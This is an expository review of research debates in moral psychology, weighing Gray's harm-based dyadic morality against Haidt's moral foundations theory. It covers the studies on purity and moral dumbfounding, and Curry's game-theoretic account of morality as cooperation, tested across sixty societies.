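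Schein and Gray also asked people to choose the more immoral of two acts, such as privately burning one's country's flag (disloyal) and secretly pledging to hire only people of one's own race (unfair). Conservatives tended to see disloyal acts as more wrong than liberals did, but they also saw them as more harmful. When participants rated acts meant to represent all five foundations, the ratings were correlated closely enough to form a single scale with an internal consistency of 0.89. Across the studies, only 12 percent of the comparisons between liberals and conservatives found a statistically significant difference.

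Haidt, Graham and Ditto replied on the same SPSP blog with an analogy to Volkswagen, which had just admitted to making diesel engines that ran differently during emissions tests. They complained that Schein and Gray had divided participants into liberals and everyone else, so the "conservatives" included moderates, some libertarians and people with no interest in politics. The samples were also small, with 79 to 111 people per study. If researchers compare two groups of 50 whose true averages differ by 0.4 standard deviations, a respectable difference in psychology, they will get a statistically significant result only about half the time. Adding moderates to the conservatives makes the true difference smaller and harder to detect.

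I think this objection defeats the claim that political differences are small, especially since the meta-analysis by Kivikangas and colleagues later found the basic differences in far larger samples. The objection is weaker against the claim that people who disagree about wrongness also disagree about harm, because that claim doesn't require the political differences to be small.

A second complaint was that the studies did not give other concerns an equal chance. Haidt, Graham and Ditto say in their SPSP post that fairness kept emerging as a concern that did not reduce to harm, and that Schein and Gray did not fully report this. The same problem affects a test of automatic associations, in which participants sorted words for impure acts (incest, bestiality, prostitution) along with words for either harm or disloyalty. The more strongly people moralized impurity, the more they associated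 it with harm rather than disloyalty, whatever their politics. Schein and Gray chose disloyalty because moral foundations theory groups purity with loyalty as "binding" foundations. But the theory treats the two as separate, so it gives no reason to expect that incest will make people think of treason. A harder test of Schein and Gray's theory would have compared words like "victim" with words like "filthy" or "degrading".

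Haidt, Graham and Ditto objected most broadly that the theories changed between a paper's introduction and its experiments. They said the claim that all morality reduces to harm became a claim that harm is "central", meaning more common or important than other concerns, which Haidt's group already believed, while moral foundations theory became a theory of completely separate modules. Schein and Gray replied that the weaker version of moral foundations theory could never be proved wrong. They quoted Haidt describing modules as "little switches in the brains of all animals", and then his group saying that foundations are "not spots in the brain". Both complaints have some merit. Overlap between judgments refutes completely separate modules, but people could still have several concerns that influence one another.

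### Can perceived harm absorb every counterexample?

Haidt's objection that no observation could count against the theory becomes more pressing as the list of possible patients grows. Ditto and colleagues saw little to gain from stretching "harm" to cover damage to spirits, institutions and traditions. Gray and his co-authors had also suggested that disgust warns people of potential suffering. Ditto and colleagues asked why hunger and thirst wouldn't then count as perceptions of harm.

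Schein and Gray answer that the theory is about what participants report, and participants may or may not report harm. They recommend asking separately how intentionally the agent acted and how much the patient suffered, preferably under time pressure, and covering acts ranging from murder to jogging. They say the theory would be false if quick perceptions of harm had no causal effect on quick judgments of immorality, after controlling for norms and negative feelings.

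That makes the theory falsifiable, but an experiment that confirmed the effect would not favor it over pluralism. Moral foundations theory includes a care foundation, so it also predicts that seeing harm will make people condemn an act. To favor Gray's theory over Haidt's, researchers would have to find that people don't condemn disloyalty or impurity when they see no harm in it.

Schein and Gray make such a finding harder to interpret by allowing values themselves to be victims. They predict that people who treat freedom or purity as good in itself see an attack on that value as damage to something vulnerable, which then causes suffering. In one of their examples, taken from Shweder's interviews, an Indian participant said that a widow who eats "hot" food will lose her sanctity and then suffer for it. The second step, the suffering, is testable, since people may or may not expect it. Without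 that step, "disloyalty harms loyalty" only restates that an act is disloyal. Schein and Gray acknowledged in 2018 that nobody had tested the prediction.

In a 2015 study by Emma Buchtel and colleagues, Chinese participants associated immorality more with uncivilized behavior than with harm, which challenges the dyadic theory. According to Schein and Gray, the participants even rated it more immoral to refuse an elderly person a seat on the bus than to murder that person. Schein and Gray suggested that the study might have measured politeness, and noted that their theory also gives norms a role. The Chinese word for "immoral" may not match the English one very well. But Schein and Gray had criticized Haidt for overruling participants who saw harm where researchers saw none, and here they doubted participants who called something immoral. If researchers can set aside such answers after seeing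 them, cross-cultural evidence is much less able to count against the theory.

### The circularity problem

Haidt, Graham and Ditto accept that dyadic completion happens, meaning that people who judge an act wrong tend to then perceive harm in it. So neither side can treat a correlation between perceived harm and wrongness as proof that perceived harm caused the judgment.

Statistical controls don't solve this. Suppose people condemn betrayals only for being disloyal, and ratings of disloyalty and wrongness correlate at 0.5. People then see harm in whatever they have condemned, so wrongness and harm correlate at 0.9. Harm has no influence on anyone's moral judgment here. But if a researcher used both disloyalty and harm to predict wrongness, the standardized coefficient for disloyalty would fall from 0.5 to about 0.12, while the one for harm would be about 0.85, making it look as though disloyalty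 mattered almost entirely because it seemed harmful.

The historical evidence is ambiguous in the same way. Schein and Gray say that masturbation became a subject of moral outrage in the 18th century because an anonymous pamphlet describing its medical horrors convinced people that it was dangerous. But the full title of the pamphlet, known as *Onania*, mentioned both the "Heinous Sin of Self Pollution" and its "Frightful Consequences", so it presented masturbation to readers as sinful and polluting as well as harmful.

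Experiments can provide better evidence, because researchers can change one thing and see what follows. Neil Hester, Keith Payne and Gray used made-up verbs, about which nobody has a prior moral opinion. Participants read sentences such as "John gished Mary" and judged them under time pressure. They condemned John more if he gished Mary than if he just gished, more if he did it intentionally than by accident, and more if Mary cried than if she laughed. The participants had no other information about gishing, so harm clearly affected their judgments. This shows that harm is enough to make people condemn something, but not that it is necessary, because the sentences didn't mention disloyalty or impurity.

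Other experiments show influence in the opposite direction. In 2013 Brittany Liu and Ditto gave people essays that argued for or against capital punishment purely on principle. The essays changed readers' moral views and their beliefs about practical matters, such as whether executions deter crime. Joshua Rottman and colleagues found influence in both directions when they taught seven-year-olds about unfamiliar actions, like covering one's head with sticks. Children who heard that an action was harmful judged it to be wrong, and still did so three months later, while those who heard that it was "just wrong" came to associate it with harm.

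The second group of children is a problem for the strict 2012 theory because they seem to have learned that the action was wrong before they saw any harm in it. Schein and Gray accept that people can learn moral rules directly, but predict that a rule will keep its intuitive force only if people come to associate it with harm. Researchers could test this prediction by teaching children two "just wrong" rules, persuading them that breaking one of the rules hurts nobody, and checking months later which rules they still believed in.

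To test whether disloyalty matters apart from harm, researchers would need to vary the two independently. Suppose someone passes a football team's tactics to its opponents. In half of the stories, the person plays for the team, and in the rest, a stranger found the plans on a train. In half of each kind, the opponents had already worked out the tactics, so the message makes no difference. Some participants would rate only harm and others only wrongness, so that answering one question couldn't affect the other. If people condemned the player more than the stranger when both seemed equally harmless, disloyalty would be contributing to their judgment. If they saw more harm in what the player did, the result would be ambiguous again, because completion could have produced the extra perceived harm. The 2018 theory could also attribute any remaining difference to norms or anger, so researchers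 would have to measure those as well.

### Different victims

Haidt, Graham and Ditto had also objected that Gray's explanation of political conflict, that liberals and conservatives see harm in different places, leaves open why they do. Emily Kubin, who co-led a set of studies published in 2026, described their purpose in similar terms in PsyPost's *New psychology research pinpoints a key factor separating liberal and conservative morality*. *Liberals and Conservatives See Different Victims* (Womick, Kubin and colleagues, 2026) proposes that people have different "assumptions of vulnerability", or beliefs about who is especially open to harm, victimization and mistreatment.

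In twelve studies, Womick and colleagues found that the political disagreements centered on four clusters of possible victims: the Environment, the Othered (such as immigrants and racial minorities), the Powerful (such as CEOs) and the Divine (such as the Bible and churches). According to the University at Buffalo (2026), liberals see the environment and minority groups as much more vulnerable than powerful people or religious things, while conservatives see all of them as about equally vulnerable. Womick and colleagues conclude that liberals tend to divide the world into groups of victims and oppressors, much as in moral typecasting, while conservatives see vulnerability as varying between individuals.

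These assumptions predicted people's moral judgments, implicit attitudes and charitable behavior. They also explained the link between ideology and moral judgment, "usually better than moral foundations". This challenges Haidt more directly than the 2015 studies did, because Womick and colleagues accept that liberals and conservatives differ and offer a rival explanation. In their experiments, changing people's assumptions of vulnerability changed their moral evaluations, so the correlations can't be entirely due to people adjusting their beliefs about victims to fit their politics.

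However, the comparison may favor assumptions of vulnerability. Specific attitudes usually predict specific judgments better than general ones do, and a question about how vulnerable immigrants are is closer to the immigration debate than a question about whether someone values loyalty in general. It would be fairer to make both questions equally specific, for example by also asking whether immigration is disloyal to one's fellow citizens. As with "gishing", the experiments show that perceived vulnerability influences moral judgment, which pluralists accept. The experiments would be evidence against separate foundations only if they showed that concerns like loyalty and purity made no difference once perceived vulnerability was held constant.

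The Divine cluster is the hardest to interpret. A Bible can't suffer, so someone who calls it vulnerable to mistreatment may be thinking of believers who would be hurt to see it burned, or may mean that there are wrong ways to treat a holy book. The first is perceived harm, but the second is close to what Haidt means by sanctity. "Mistreatment" already implies wrongdoing, so using the word brings back some of the circularity. Researchers could separate the two meanings by asking who, if anyone, would suffer if a Bible burned in an empty house and nobody found out.

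## The dispute over purity and harmless wrongs (2000–2023)

Betrayal and cheating usually hurt somebody, so Gray's side can easily explain why people condemn them. Purity violations are harder to explain, because people can break a rule about sex, food or the dead in private, with everyone's consent, and leave no trace. If many people condemn such acts without perceiving harm in them, then wrongness is not just perceived harm. If they do perceive harm, and condemn the acts only because of it, pluralists lose their best example, although loyalty or fairness could still be a separate concern.

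### Julie and Mark

In *Moral dumbfounding*, Björklund, Haidt and Murphy (2000) interviewed about 30 University of Virginia students. In one story they used, Julie and Mark, a sister and brother on vacation in France, decide it would be fun to have sex. She is on the pill and he uses a condom. They enjoy it, decide not to do it again, and keep it a secret, which makes them feel closer. In another story, a woman cooks and eats a piece of a corpse from the pathology lab where she works. The interviewers also offered the students a glass of juice after dipping a sterilized cockroach in it, and asked them to sign away their souls. As Rita Astuti and Maurice Bloch explain in *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, the researchers expected students to reason calmly about whether Heinz should steal a drug to save his dying wife, but to reject the other acts without being able to say why.

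The interviewer argued with the students' reasons. If someone mentioned birth defects, the interviewer pointed to the contraception, and if someone mentioned emotional damage, to the story, which ruled it out. The share of students who thought it was all right for Julie and Mark to have sex rose from 20 percent to 32 percent. Many of the others ran out of reasons but still said they just knew it was wrong, which the researchers called moral dumbfounding. Haidt concluded that the judgment came from a flash of revulsion and that the reasons came later. Lecture notes by the philosopher Stephen Butterfill quote a follow-up in which half of the participants did a distracting task at the same time. The distraction made dumbfounding more common but did not change their verdicts, as one would expect if the verdicts did not depend on reasoning.

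This threatens a harm theory only if the students believed that the sex was harmless. In *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) asked 24 students to rate from 0 to 100 how believable they found parts of the story. The students readily believed that the couple would keep the secret (83 on average), but not that the relationship would be unaffected (25) or that there would be no bad consequences for the couple or those close to them (20).

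In a second study, Royzman and colleagues recreated the original interviews with 28 students. Twenty-one objected to the sex, and all 19 of those who heard the counterargument kept their verdict. Fifteen agreed at some point that they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong. Yet when asked directly, all 21 said they could not believe there would be no bad consequences. Most of those confronted with this inconsistency said they had felt pressured, or had thought they were supposed to answer as if no harm had occurred.

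In the third study, 53 students gave their verdict and, four weeks later, their beliefs about the consequences. They also judged whether breaking a moral norm just for fun is wrong when nobody is harmed. Only 14 both accepted that the sex was harmless and thought that harmless norm-breaking was acceptable, so only they had no reason to object. Four of them had objected anyway. When interviewed, one said he had only been describing society's view, one changed her verdict, one changed her view of harmless norm-breaking, and one was dumbfounded.

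These studies show that students had reasons, though not always about harm. In the second study, ten of the 21 who objected cited norms, such as that incest is inherently immoral. In the third, 42 percent thought that breaking a moral norm for fun was wrong even if it harmed nobody, although most of them defended this view by citing bad consequences for people in general. Still, it follows from the figures that at least 29 of the 36 students who condemned the sex doubted that it was harmless. But Royzman and colleagues accept that these students may have expected harm because they already thought the sex was wrong, as dyadic completion predicts.

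Cillian McHugh's group objected that agreeing with a reason on a list doesn't show that a judgment is based on it. The group excluded participants only if they had also mentioned the reason unprompted and, in later studies, applied it consistently to other cases. In *Just wrong?*, McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) estimated the rate of false exclusions at 50 percent under Royzman's criteria and below 10 percent under the stricter ones. With the stricter criteria, they again found dumbfounding, though it seems to be less common than Haidt had suggested.

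McHugh and colleagues explain dumbfounding without a harm template or a purity foundation. They argue that people learn to classify a taboo act as wrong without ever discussing why. In 2016, for instance, a committee of the Scottish Parliament took less than a minute to reject a petition to legalize incest between consenting adults. Gray can also accept that some people are dumbfounded, because he thinks people perceive harm intuitively and may not be able to put it into words. Dumbfounding therefore provides evidence about how well people can explain their judgments, but little about whether harm produced them.

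### Asking whether anyone was hurt

In *Haidt et al.'s Case for Moral Pluralism Revisited*, the philosopher Tanya de Villiers-Botha makes a related criticism of the 1993 interviews about the flag, the dog and the chicken. The interviewers asked whether anyone was "hurt". De Villiers-Botha points out that this is narrower than "harmed", especially for people who have also heard a story about a girl pushing a boy off a swing. "Anyone" suggests an individual, so participants who thought the act damaged the community or offended God might still have answered no. The interviewers also asked participants to imagine seeing the act, and some may have counted their own distress as a harm.

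The wording clearly makes the answers less informative, but some participants still looked beyond living individuals and named the country or the dead mother's spirit as a victim. Distress explains less, because most of the Philadelphia students said that the acts would bother them, yet few wanted to punish anyone. For distress to explain the difference between the groups, the poorer participants would have to have been much readier to treat it as a harm. De Villiers-Botha suggests that the groups may have differed in their beliefs about what can be harmed, perhaps because the students were less religious, but Haidt and colleagues did not measure those beliefs.

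The criticism doesn't vindicate Gray either. De Villiers-Botha objects that Gray's definition of harm relies on the word "damage" without defining it. In Royzman and colleagues' own results with the flag story, only seven of 26 students at the University of Pennsylvania called the woman's act morally wrong, and they appealed to respect for the nation's history and for the flag as a symbol. Without a definition of damage, it is unclear whether disrespect for a symbol counts.

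### Accidents, doses and acts against oneself

Another way to test whether purity is separate from harm is to change a feature of an act and see whether judgments of harmful and impure acts change in the same way. Liane Young and Rebecca Saxe varied intent in 2011 and found that it affected judgments of both harm and incest, but affected judgments of incest less. Participants judged accidental incest, in which the couple did not know they were related, more harshly than accidental harm, but they judged failed attempts to harm someone more harshly than failed attempts to commit incest.

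Dungan and Young (2011) argue that such differences in how people judge harm and purity suggest that the two kinds of rules have different functions. Rules against harm govern how people treat each other, so it makes sense to consider intent. If purity rules began as protection against contamination, intent should matter less, because rotten meat makes people ill even if they don't know it is rotten.

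Young and Saxe's result is awkward for dyadic morality, whose template for wrongness includes an intentional agent. However, people who disregard intent may still care about harm. Astuti and Bloch report that people in Madagascar expect incest to have catastrophic consequences, and argue that this expectation makes intent irrelevant to their judgments of it. *Intentionality, Morality, and the Incest Taboo in Madagascar* questions part of this explanation, since people's inability to say how incest causes disaster is no reason for them to ignore whether it was deliberate. But if Astuti and Bloch are right about the judgments themselves, people can perceive harm and judge an act wrong without requiring an intentional agent. That would support some harm theory, though not quite Gray's.

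Many purity rules are about what people do to themselves. In 2013 Alek Chakroff, James Dungan and Young found that people tend to see acts against oneself as impure and acts against others as harmful. Intent also mattered less for acts against oneself, so some of the apparent difference between purity and harm may depend on who is affected. In 2017 Dungan, Chakroff and Young varied both the type of act and who it affected. What perpetrators did to themselves, relative to what they did to others, mattered more in judgments of impure acts than in judgments of harmful ones. Perceived harm predicted wrongness whether people acted on themselves or on others, as Gray would expect. Perceived impurity predicted wrongness better when people acted on themselves, and a theory about an agent and a separate victim fits those acts least well.

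A 2014 study by Joshua Rottman, Deborah Kelemen and Young is more of a challenge to Gray. American adults read obituaries of people who had died by homicide or suicide. Perceived harm predicted how wrong they found the homicides but not the suicides, even though the researchers asked about harm to others, to the dead person and to God. Whatever their religion or politics, participants condemned suicide more if they believed it had tainted the person's soul. Gray replied in a published comment that harm does predict judgments of suicide, and Rottman's team answered that purity matters more. Gray could call a tainted soul a harmed one, since his theory allows a soul to be a victim, but participants who thought of it that way could have said so when asked about harm to the dead person.

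Rottman and Young also reported in 2019 that people think it is worse to starve many goats than to starve one, but that the number matters less when the offense is having sex with them. Research on character fits this pattern, since people expect someone who has committed an impure act to commit harmful ones later.

### Impure or just weird?

All these comparisons depend on which acts researchers choose. In 2015 Gray and Jonathan Keeney argued that the usual impure acts are weirder and milder than the usual harmful ones. Eating pizza off a corpse, for example, is stranger than murder but less severe. Gray, DiMaggio and colleagues (2022), in *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology*, say that differences between judgments of harm and purity disappear when studies control for weirdness and severity. They explain the goat result by arguing that having sex with even one goat is so unusual that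 it reveals most of what people want to know about the person's character, so further goats add little information.

Jesse Graham objected in a published reply, *Explaining Away Differences in Moral Judgment*, and Gray answered that his work had disconfirmed moral foundations theory on its own terms. Pluralists can argue that weirdness is part of what makes an act impure, so controlling for it removes some of what they want to study. For this reason, Rottman and Young chose not to match their acts for weirdness. But someone can think pornography is impure without thinking it is rare, so researchers could compare common impure acts with common harmful ones, as Gray rightly asks.

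Weirdness and severity do not easily explain the results on intent, though. People judged accidental incest more harshly than accidental harm, but attempted incest less harshly than attempted harm. If they were simply harsher about strange acts, they should have judged incest more harshly in both cases, and if incest just seemed milder, they should have been more lenient about it in both.

Gray and colleagues also report that ratings of how harmful and how impure an act is correlate at more than 0.86. Participants even rated the harmful acts as more impure than the acts that researchers had written to be impure. This suggests that people often use "impure" to mean "bad", which is a problem for studies that measure purity by asking people how impure an act is.

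But two concerns can be highly correlated without being the same. Between the ages of 5 and 15, children with bigger feet know more words, because both foot size and vocabulary increase with age. Severity could explain the correlation between the two concerns in the same way. Murder is bad in almost every way and littering in hardly any, so ratings of almost any two faults will rise together across a list of acts that includes both. The correlation might be much lower among equally serious acts, just as shoe size barely predicts vocabulary among ten-year-olds.

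A correlation of 0.87 also leaves about a quarter of the variation in one rating unexplained by the other (1 − 0.87² ≈ 0.24). Some of this is noise from people answering inconsistently. One estimate in the review, 0.89, is a latent correlation, which corrects for such noise. Two ratings of exactly the same thing should have a latent correlation of 1.

### The search for a purity emotion

If purity had its own mechanism, it might also have its own emotion. The 1999 experiment that matched disgust to violations of divinity seemed to support this. But in 2015, Daryl Cameron, Kristen Lindquist and Gray reviewed the research on morality and emotion and found no evidence of specific links between kinds of moral content and particular emotions.

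Some of the evidence for disgust seems to come from disgusting details in the stories. Royzman and others found in 2014 that when violations of divinity involved no risk of infection, people mostly responded with anger. Gray and colleagues describe another experiment, in which researchers observed people's faces as they listened to recordings of wrongs. Purity violations produced more angry expressions than disgusted ones, and also more smiles, which suggests that some of the stories are funny. These results conflict with the earlier study by Cannon and colleagues, in which purity violations produced the strongest disgust expressions.

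Gray's side argues that disgust cannot be what makes an act seem immoral, because people find many things disgusting without moralizing them. Zhang and colleagues describe a study in which Schein, Gray and others asked people about 24 disgusting things, including cockroaches on the floor, oral sex and deceiving a friend. Ratings of harm best separated the immoral ones from the merely disgusting ones. This test is fairly easy to pass, because pluralists would also expect people to see more harm in deceiving a friend than in cockroaches. It would be harder if pluralists considered all the immoral acts on the list harmless.

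Researchers also tested whether disgusting people with dirty desks, unpleasant videos or a spray that smelled of flatulence made them judge more harshly. Early studies reported that it did. Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin published a meta-analysis of the experiments in 2015. According to Gray and colleagues' summary, the average effect was only 0.11 standard deviations, and it fell to −0.01 after a correction for journals' tendency to publish positive results. The effect was larger for other wrongs than for impure ones, the opposite of what one would expect from a purity mechanism. A later large-scale replication also found little sign of an effect.

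These experiments count against the idea that any disgust a person happens to feel will affect their moral judgment. They provide less evidence about disgust at the act itself. A juror who feels sick from a bad lunch may well be able to set the feeling aside, but disgust at what the defendant did could still affect the verdict.

Gray, MacCormack and colleagues (2022), in *The Affective Harm Account (AHA) of Moral Judgment*, separate bodily arousal from people's assessment of how disgusting an act is. They gave some participants propranolol, a drug that reduces bodily arousal by blocking some of the effects of adrenaline. The drug seemed to make people more lenient about impure acts only indirectly, by making the acts seem less disgusting. Perceived harm also predicted condemnation. On this account, harm and feeling both contribute to moral judgment, so even Gray's side no longer treats disgust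 as irrelevant.

### Nine meanings of purity

In their 2022 review, Gray and colleagues also examined what researchers mean by purity. They collected 158 papers from 1990 to 2019 that defined the term, 135 of which also measured it. They identified about nine meanings, and the average definition combined three or four of them.

| Meaning | Papers using it | Example from a study |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding what disgusts people | 137 | Disapproving of revolting acts even if they harm nobody |
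| Avoiding infection | 129 | Not eating rotten meat |
| Chastity and sexual taboos | 124 | Valuing chastity in teenagers |
| Keeping to the natural order | 87 | Not doing anything "unnatural" |
| Respecting God | 81 | Following religious beliefs |
| Protecting the soul | 79 | Not signing a paper that sells one's soul |
| Self-control | 40 | Controlling one's desires |
| Not being immoral in general | 37 | Not lying or gossiping |
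| Having pure thoughts | 24 | Meditating to keep the mind clean |

About three-quarters of the definitions explicitly or implicitly contrasted purity with harm. Gray and colleagues think this is why the concept is messy. "Not harm" describes a wide range of acts that may have nothing else in common, much as "not a cat" describes both worms and woodpeckers. Defining purity this way also makes theories about it hard to refute, because a researcher whose prediction fails for sexual taboos can always test it again on food.

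Of the 135 papers that measured purity, 19 (14 percent) used a measure that fully matched their definition. A mismatched paper might, for instance, define purity as protecting the soul but measure concern about germs. The test was strict, since any discrepancy counted, even when a measure covered three of a definition's four meanings. Still, the mismatches mean that two studies of "purity" often examine different things.

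The most widely used measure, the questionnaire for moral foundations theory, has further problems. It asks whether it matters that someone acted in a way God would approve of, so an atheist who cares deeply about purity may still get a low score. It also asks about chastity, which conservatives tend to value more. Gray and colleagues suggest that a scale with questions about yoga or juice cleanses might make purity look like a liberal concern. *Liberals Condemn Sacrilege Too*, a 2015 paper by Jeremy Frimer, Caitlin Tell and Haidt, uses the example of the "harmless desecration" of Cerro Torre, a mountain in Patagonia. Gray's side cites it to show that purity is not unique to conservatives. But if those who condemned the desecration saw it as harmless, it is also an example of the harmless wrongs that Gray says hardly exist.

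One limitation of the review is that Gray and colleagues, who say openly that they favor dyadic morality, did the coding themselves, though they published all 158 definitions so that others could check it. A more basic one is that confusion among psychologists doesn't prove that ordinary people's sense of purity is confused. Better evidence comes from studies in which DiMaggio, Kachanoff and Gray asked Americans to compare the stories that researchers use. Participants found the purity stories less similar to one another than the harm or loyalty stories, and thought they fit the definition of purity less well than the other stories fit theirs.

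The review finds that researchers measure harm much more consistently than purity, using acts such as murder, assault and child abuse. But Gray's explanation of purity relies on a much broader idea of harm, which includes damage to souls and to the social order. For a fair comparison, researchers would need to test whether people see such damage as the same kind of thing as an assault.

### Abstract harms

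Even if purity is only a loose label, Gray's side has to explain why people condemn the acts it covers. In *Purity is still a problem*, DiMaggio, Gray and Kachanoff (2023) attribute this to "abstract harms", acts that some people think cause suffering indirectly. They were responding to a theory that purity rules train people in self-control. They say this theory cannot explain why anyone would moralize rolling in urine. They suggest that people may ask what would happen if everyone did what one person is doing. One person who catches as many fish as possible does little damage, but the ocean could not survive everyone doing it. A puritan might think that a society without sexual restraint would neglect its poor.

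This is a plausible account of some objections. Opponents of same-sex marriage, for example, often say that it will weaken the family and so leave children without moral guidance. But people can imagine how almost anything they dislike might lead to suffering. DiMaggio and colleagues cite data in which perceived harm predicts moral judgment across many kinds of acts, but completion would produce the same pattern.

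Pluralists can no longer rely on the Julie and Mark story as an example of a wrong that everyone agrees is harmless, or on disgust as the signature of a purity module. Their strongest remaining evidence is the way intent affects judgments of incest and the way beliefs about the soul predict judgments of suicide. Gray's side has shown that people see harm in many supposedly harmless acts, but not that they would approve of those acts if they saw no harm in them.

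Replacing purity with narrower concepts may not help monism much. Gray and colleagues recommend studying several such concepts, including avoiding infection, following a group's norms, preventing abstract harms, and judging whether someone would be a reliable partner. Only one of these is explicitly about harm. If the others turn out to work by separate processes, pluralists will have several foundations in place of purity.

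## Morality as cooperation (from 2016)

Haidt looked for things that people everywhere react to, which left critics asking why the list of foundations should stop at five. Oliver Scott Curry, an anthropologist at Oxford, wanted a theory that would specify in advance what belongs on the list. In *Morality as Cooperation*, Curry (2016) argued that morality is a collection of evolved and invented solutions to recurrent problems of cooperation. He distinguishes these problems using game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Each problem should have its own set of moral rules, or cooperative domain. Curry's seven domains are family, group, reciprocity, heroism, deference, fairness and property, and they do not include Haidt's care or purity.

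Like Rai and Fiske, Curry is a monist about the purpose of morality and a pluralist about its content. The theory explains less about mental processes. Commenting on *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019), the psychologist Paul Bloom objected that the theory was not a psychological one. Curry and colleagues replied that it is a theory of function that yields predictions about the mind. But to predict several innate moral mechanisms, they also had to assume that at least some of the machinery is innate. Without that assumption, a single process such as Gray's could in principle produce all seven kinds of rule.

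### Seven problems

Poker is a zero-sum game, because every dollar one player wins is a dollar someone else loses. Carrying a sofa upstairs is a non-zero-sum game, because two people who manage it together are both better off. Even enemies are in a non-zero-sum game if both would gain by avoiding a fight. People in non-zero-sum games can fail to get these shared gains, and the problems Curry describes are different ways of failing.

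The family domain comes from kin selection. A gene that makes people help their relatives can spread if *rb* > *c*, where *c* is the cost to the helper, *b* is the benefit to the relative, and *r* is how closely they are related (1/2 for full siblings, 1/8 for first cousins). Suppose someone gives up one unit of food so that a relative gains three. For a sibling, 1/2 × 3 = 1.5, which is more than the 1 given up, so the gene can spread. For a first cousin, 1/8 × 3 = 0.375, which is too little. Curry predicts that people will think it good to care for children, help relatives and avoid inbreeding. The helper may lose out, so both sides win only if winning is measured by the spread of the gene.

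Group loyalty comes from coordination problems. Two drivers meeting on a narrow road are safe if both keep left or both keep right. Neither has any reason to cheat, but each needs to know what the other will do, which they can learn from traditions, leaders and badges of membership. Curry infers that people will approve of joining in, adopting local customs and favoring their own group. However, Curry and colleagues later included going to war for one's group as an example of group loyalty, and a soldier often does have a reason to cheat, since deserting is safer. That makes war more like the next problem than like choosing a side of the road.

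Reciprocity comes from exchange. Suppose each of two neighbors can do a favor that leaves them 1 point worse off and the other 3 points better off. If both help, each gains 2, and if neither does, each gains 0. But whatever one neighbor does, the other is 1 point better off not helping, so in this prisoner's dilemma two selfish neighbors who meet only once will both refuse. If they expect to meet again, each can keep helping only as long as the other does. Cheating then brings 3 once and nothing afterwards, while helping brings 2 every time. Helping is at least as good as cheating if the chance of another meeting is always at least one in three. Curry derives trust, gratitude, revenge and making amends from this problem.

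The remaining four domains are ways of settling conflicts over food, land or mates without injury. If both sides can tell who would win a fight, the weaker does better to give way at once. Curry derives heroism and deference from such contests. Heroism covers displays of strength such as bravery, and deference covers humility, obedience and respect. People can also divide the disputed resource, which gives the domain of fairness, or leave it with whoever had it first, which gives the domain of property.

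Curry derives fairness from models in which people divide a resource in proportion to their bargaining power, so they get equal shares only if they are equally powerful. A landlord who can wait for months has more bargaining power than a laborer who needs to eat tonight, so the models predict a split that favors the landlord, which many people would call unfair.

### Who owns the mango tree?

In the 2005 doctoral thesis *Morality as Natural History*, Curry had already grouped the main non-zero-sum games into coordination games, prisoner's dilemmas and hawk–dove. Hawk–dove shows how a rule about property can arise among people who care only about themselves. Suppose two people want the fruit of a mango tree, worth 4 to either of them. A hawk always fights for it, and a dove never does. If two hawks meet, each has an even chance of gaining 4 or losing 10 through injury, for an average of −3.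 If a hawk meets a dove, the hawk takes all the fruit, and two doves share it.

Another strategy is to fight after reaching the tree first and give way otherwise. The table shows the average result for the person using each strategy if everyone arrives first half of the time.

| Strategy | Against a hawk | Against a dove | Against someone who respects possession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fight (hawk) | −3 | 4 | 0.5 |
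| Always give way (dove) | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Fight only if first | −1.5 | 3 | 2 |

If everyone respects possession, everyone averages 2. A person who starts fighting for every tree averages 0.5, and one who always gives way averages 1. Since nobody can do better by changing strategy alone, the rule is an equilibrium. If everyone were a dove, they would also average 2, but this would not last because a single hawk among them would get 4. With only hawks and doves, the population settles at 40 percent hawks and everyone averages 1.2, which is worse than under the possession rule because that rule prevents fights.

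But the opposite rule, that whoever arrives *second* gets the tree, works equally well in this game, because it also tells each person when to fight and when to give way, and everyone again averages 2. To explain why people respect first possession, the theory needs facts from outside the game, for example that nobody would bother to tend a tree if any passer-by could claim it. The mathematics shows that a society can benefit from having some rule, but it often doesn't show which rule that will be.

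It also doesn't explain why people consider the rule *moral*. Bloom asks why cooperation isn't just something people like, as they like ice cream. Rats and dogs cooperate too, presumably without any idea of duty. Curry and colleagues answer that a preference is enough for someone acting alone, but people who want to cooperate have to agree on a standard, so they treat the standard as objective. This is plausible for rules that need agreement, but drivers also need to agree on a side of the road, and they can do so knowing the choice is arbitrary.

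### Sixty societies

If the theory is right, people everywhere should approve of all seven kinds of cooperation. Curry and colleagues tested this with the Human Relations Area Files, an archive of writing about hundreds of societies. They used a sample of 60 societies from six regions, chosen to be as independent of one another as possible. The archive had at least 1,200 pages on each society, and a trained ethnographer had lived in each for more than a year. The researchers collected paragraphs that the archive had indexed under ethics or norms, and used keywords to find more. This gave 3,460 paragraphs from 603 sources, published between 1704 and 2009.

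Curry and Mullins read every paragraph and recorded whether it presented any of the seven behaviors as morally good or bad. A third reader, who did not know the hypothesis, then coded the 1,426 paragraphs Curry and Mullins had found relevant. Agreement between the two sets of codes was moderate, with a kappa of 0.58, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The three readers settled their disagreements by discussion. In the end, 761 paragraphs contained 962 moral evaluations, and 961 of the evaluations were positive.

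| Domain | Positive evaluations | Societies where they appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Family | 214 | 78% |
| Group | 127 | 73% |
| Reciprocity | 151 | 72% |
| Bravery (for heroism) | 101 | 53% |
| Deference | 133 | 58% |
| Fairness | 17 | 15% |
| Property | 218 | 90% |

The exception came from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where people admired those who stole openly because it showed they were not afraid, though seven other paragraphs about Chuuk supported respect for property. On average, societies had evidence for 4.4 of the seven domains, and the frequency did not differ reliably between regions. Societies with more paragraphs in the archive tended to show more of the domains (correlation of 0.43), so many of the gaps probably reflect what ethnographers happened to write down.

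The near-perfect score is less impressive than it looks because the search terms, which Curry and colleagues list in a supplement, include words that already express approval or disapproval, such as "hero", "coward", "thief", "betray" and "loyalty". A paragraph that calls someone a coward, for example, is unlikely to be praising them. The instructions also told coders to count the mere mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" as a positive evaluation. However, the terms for family did include "nepotism", which is critical of favoring relatives. More generally, *Gods are watching and so what?* warns that studies of coded ethnographies suffer from systematic gaps in the data and outdated coding schemes.

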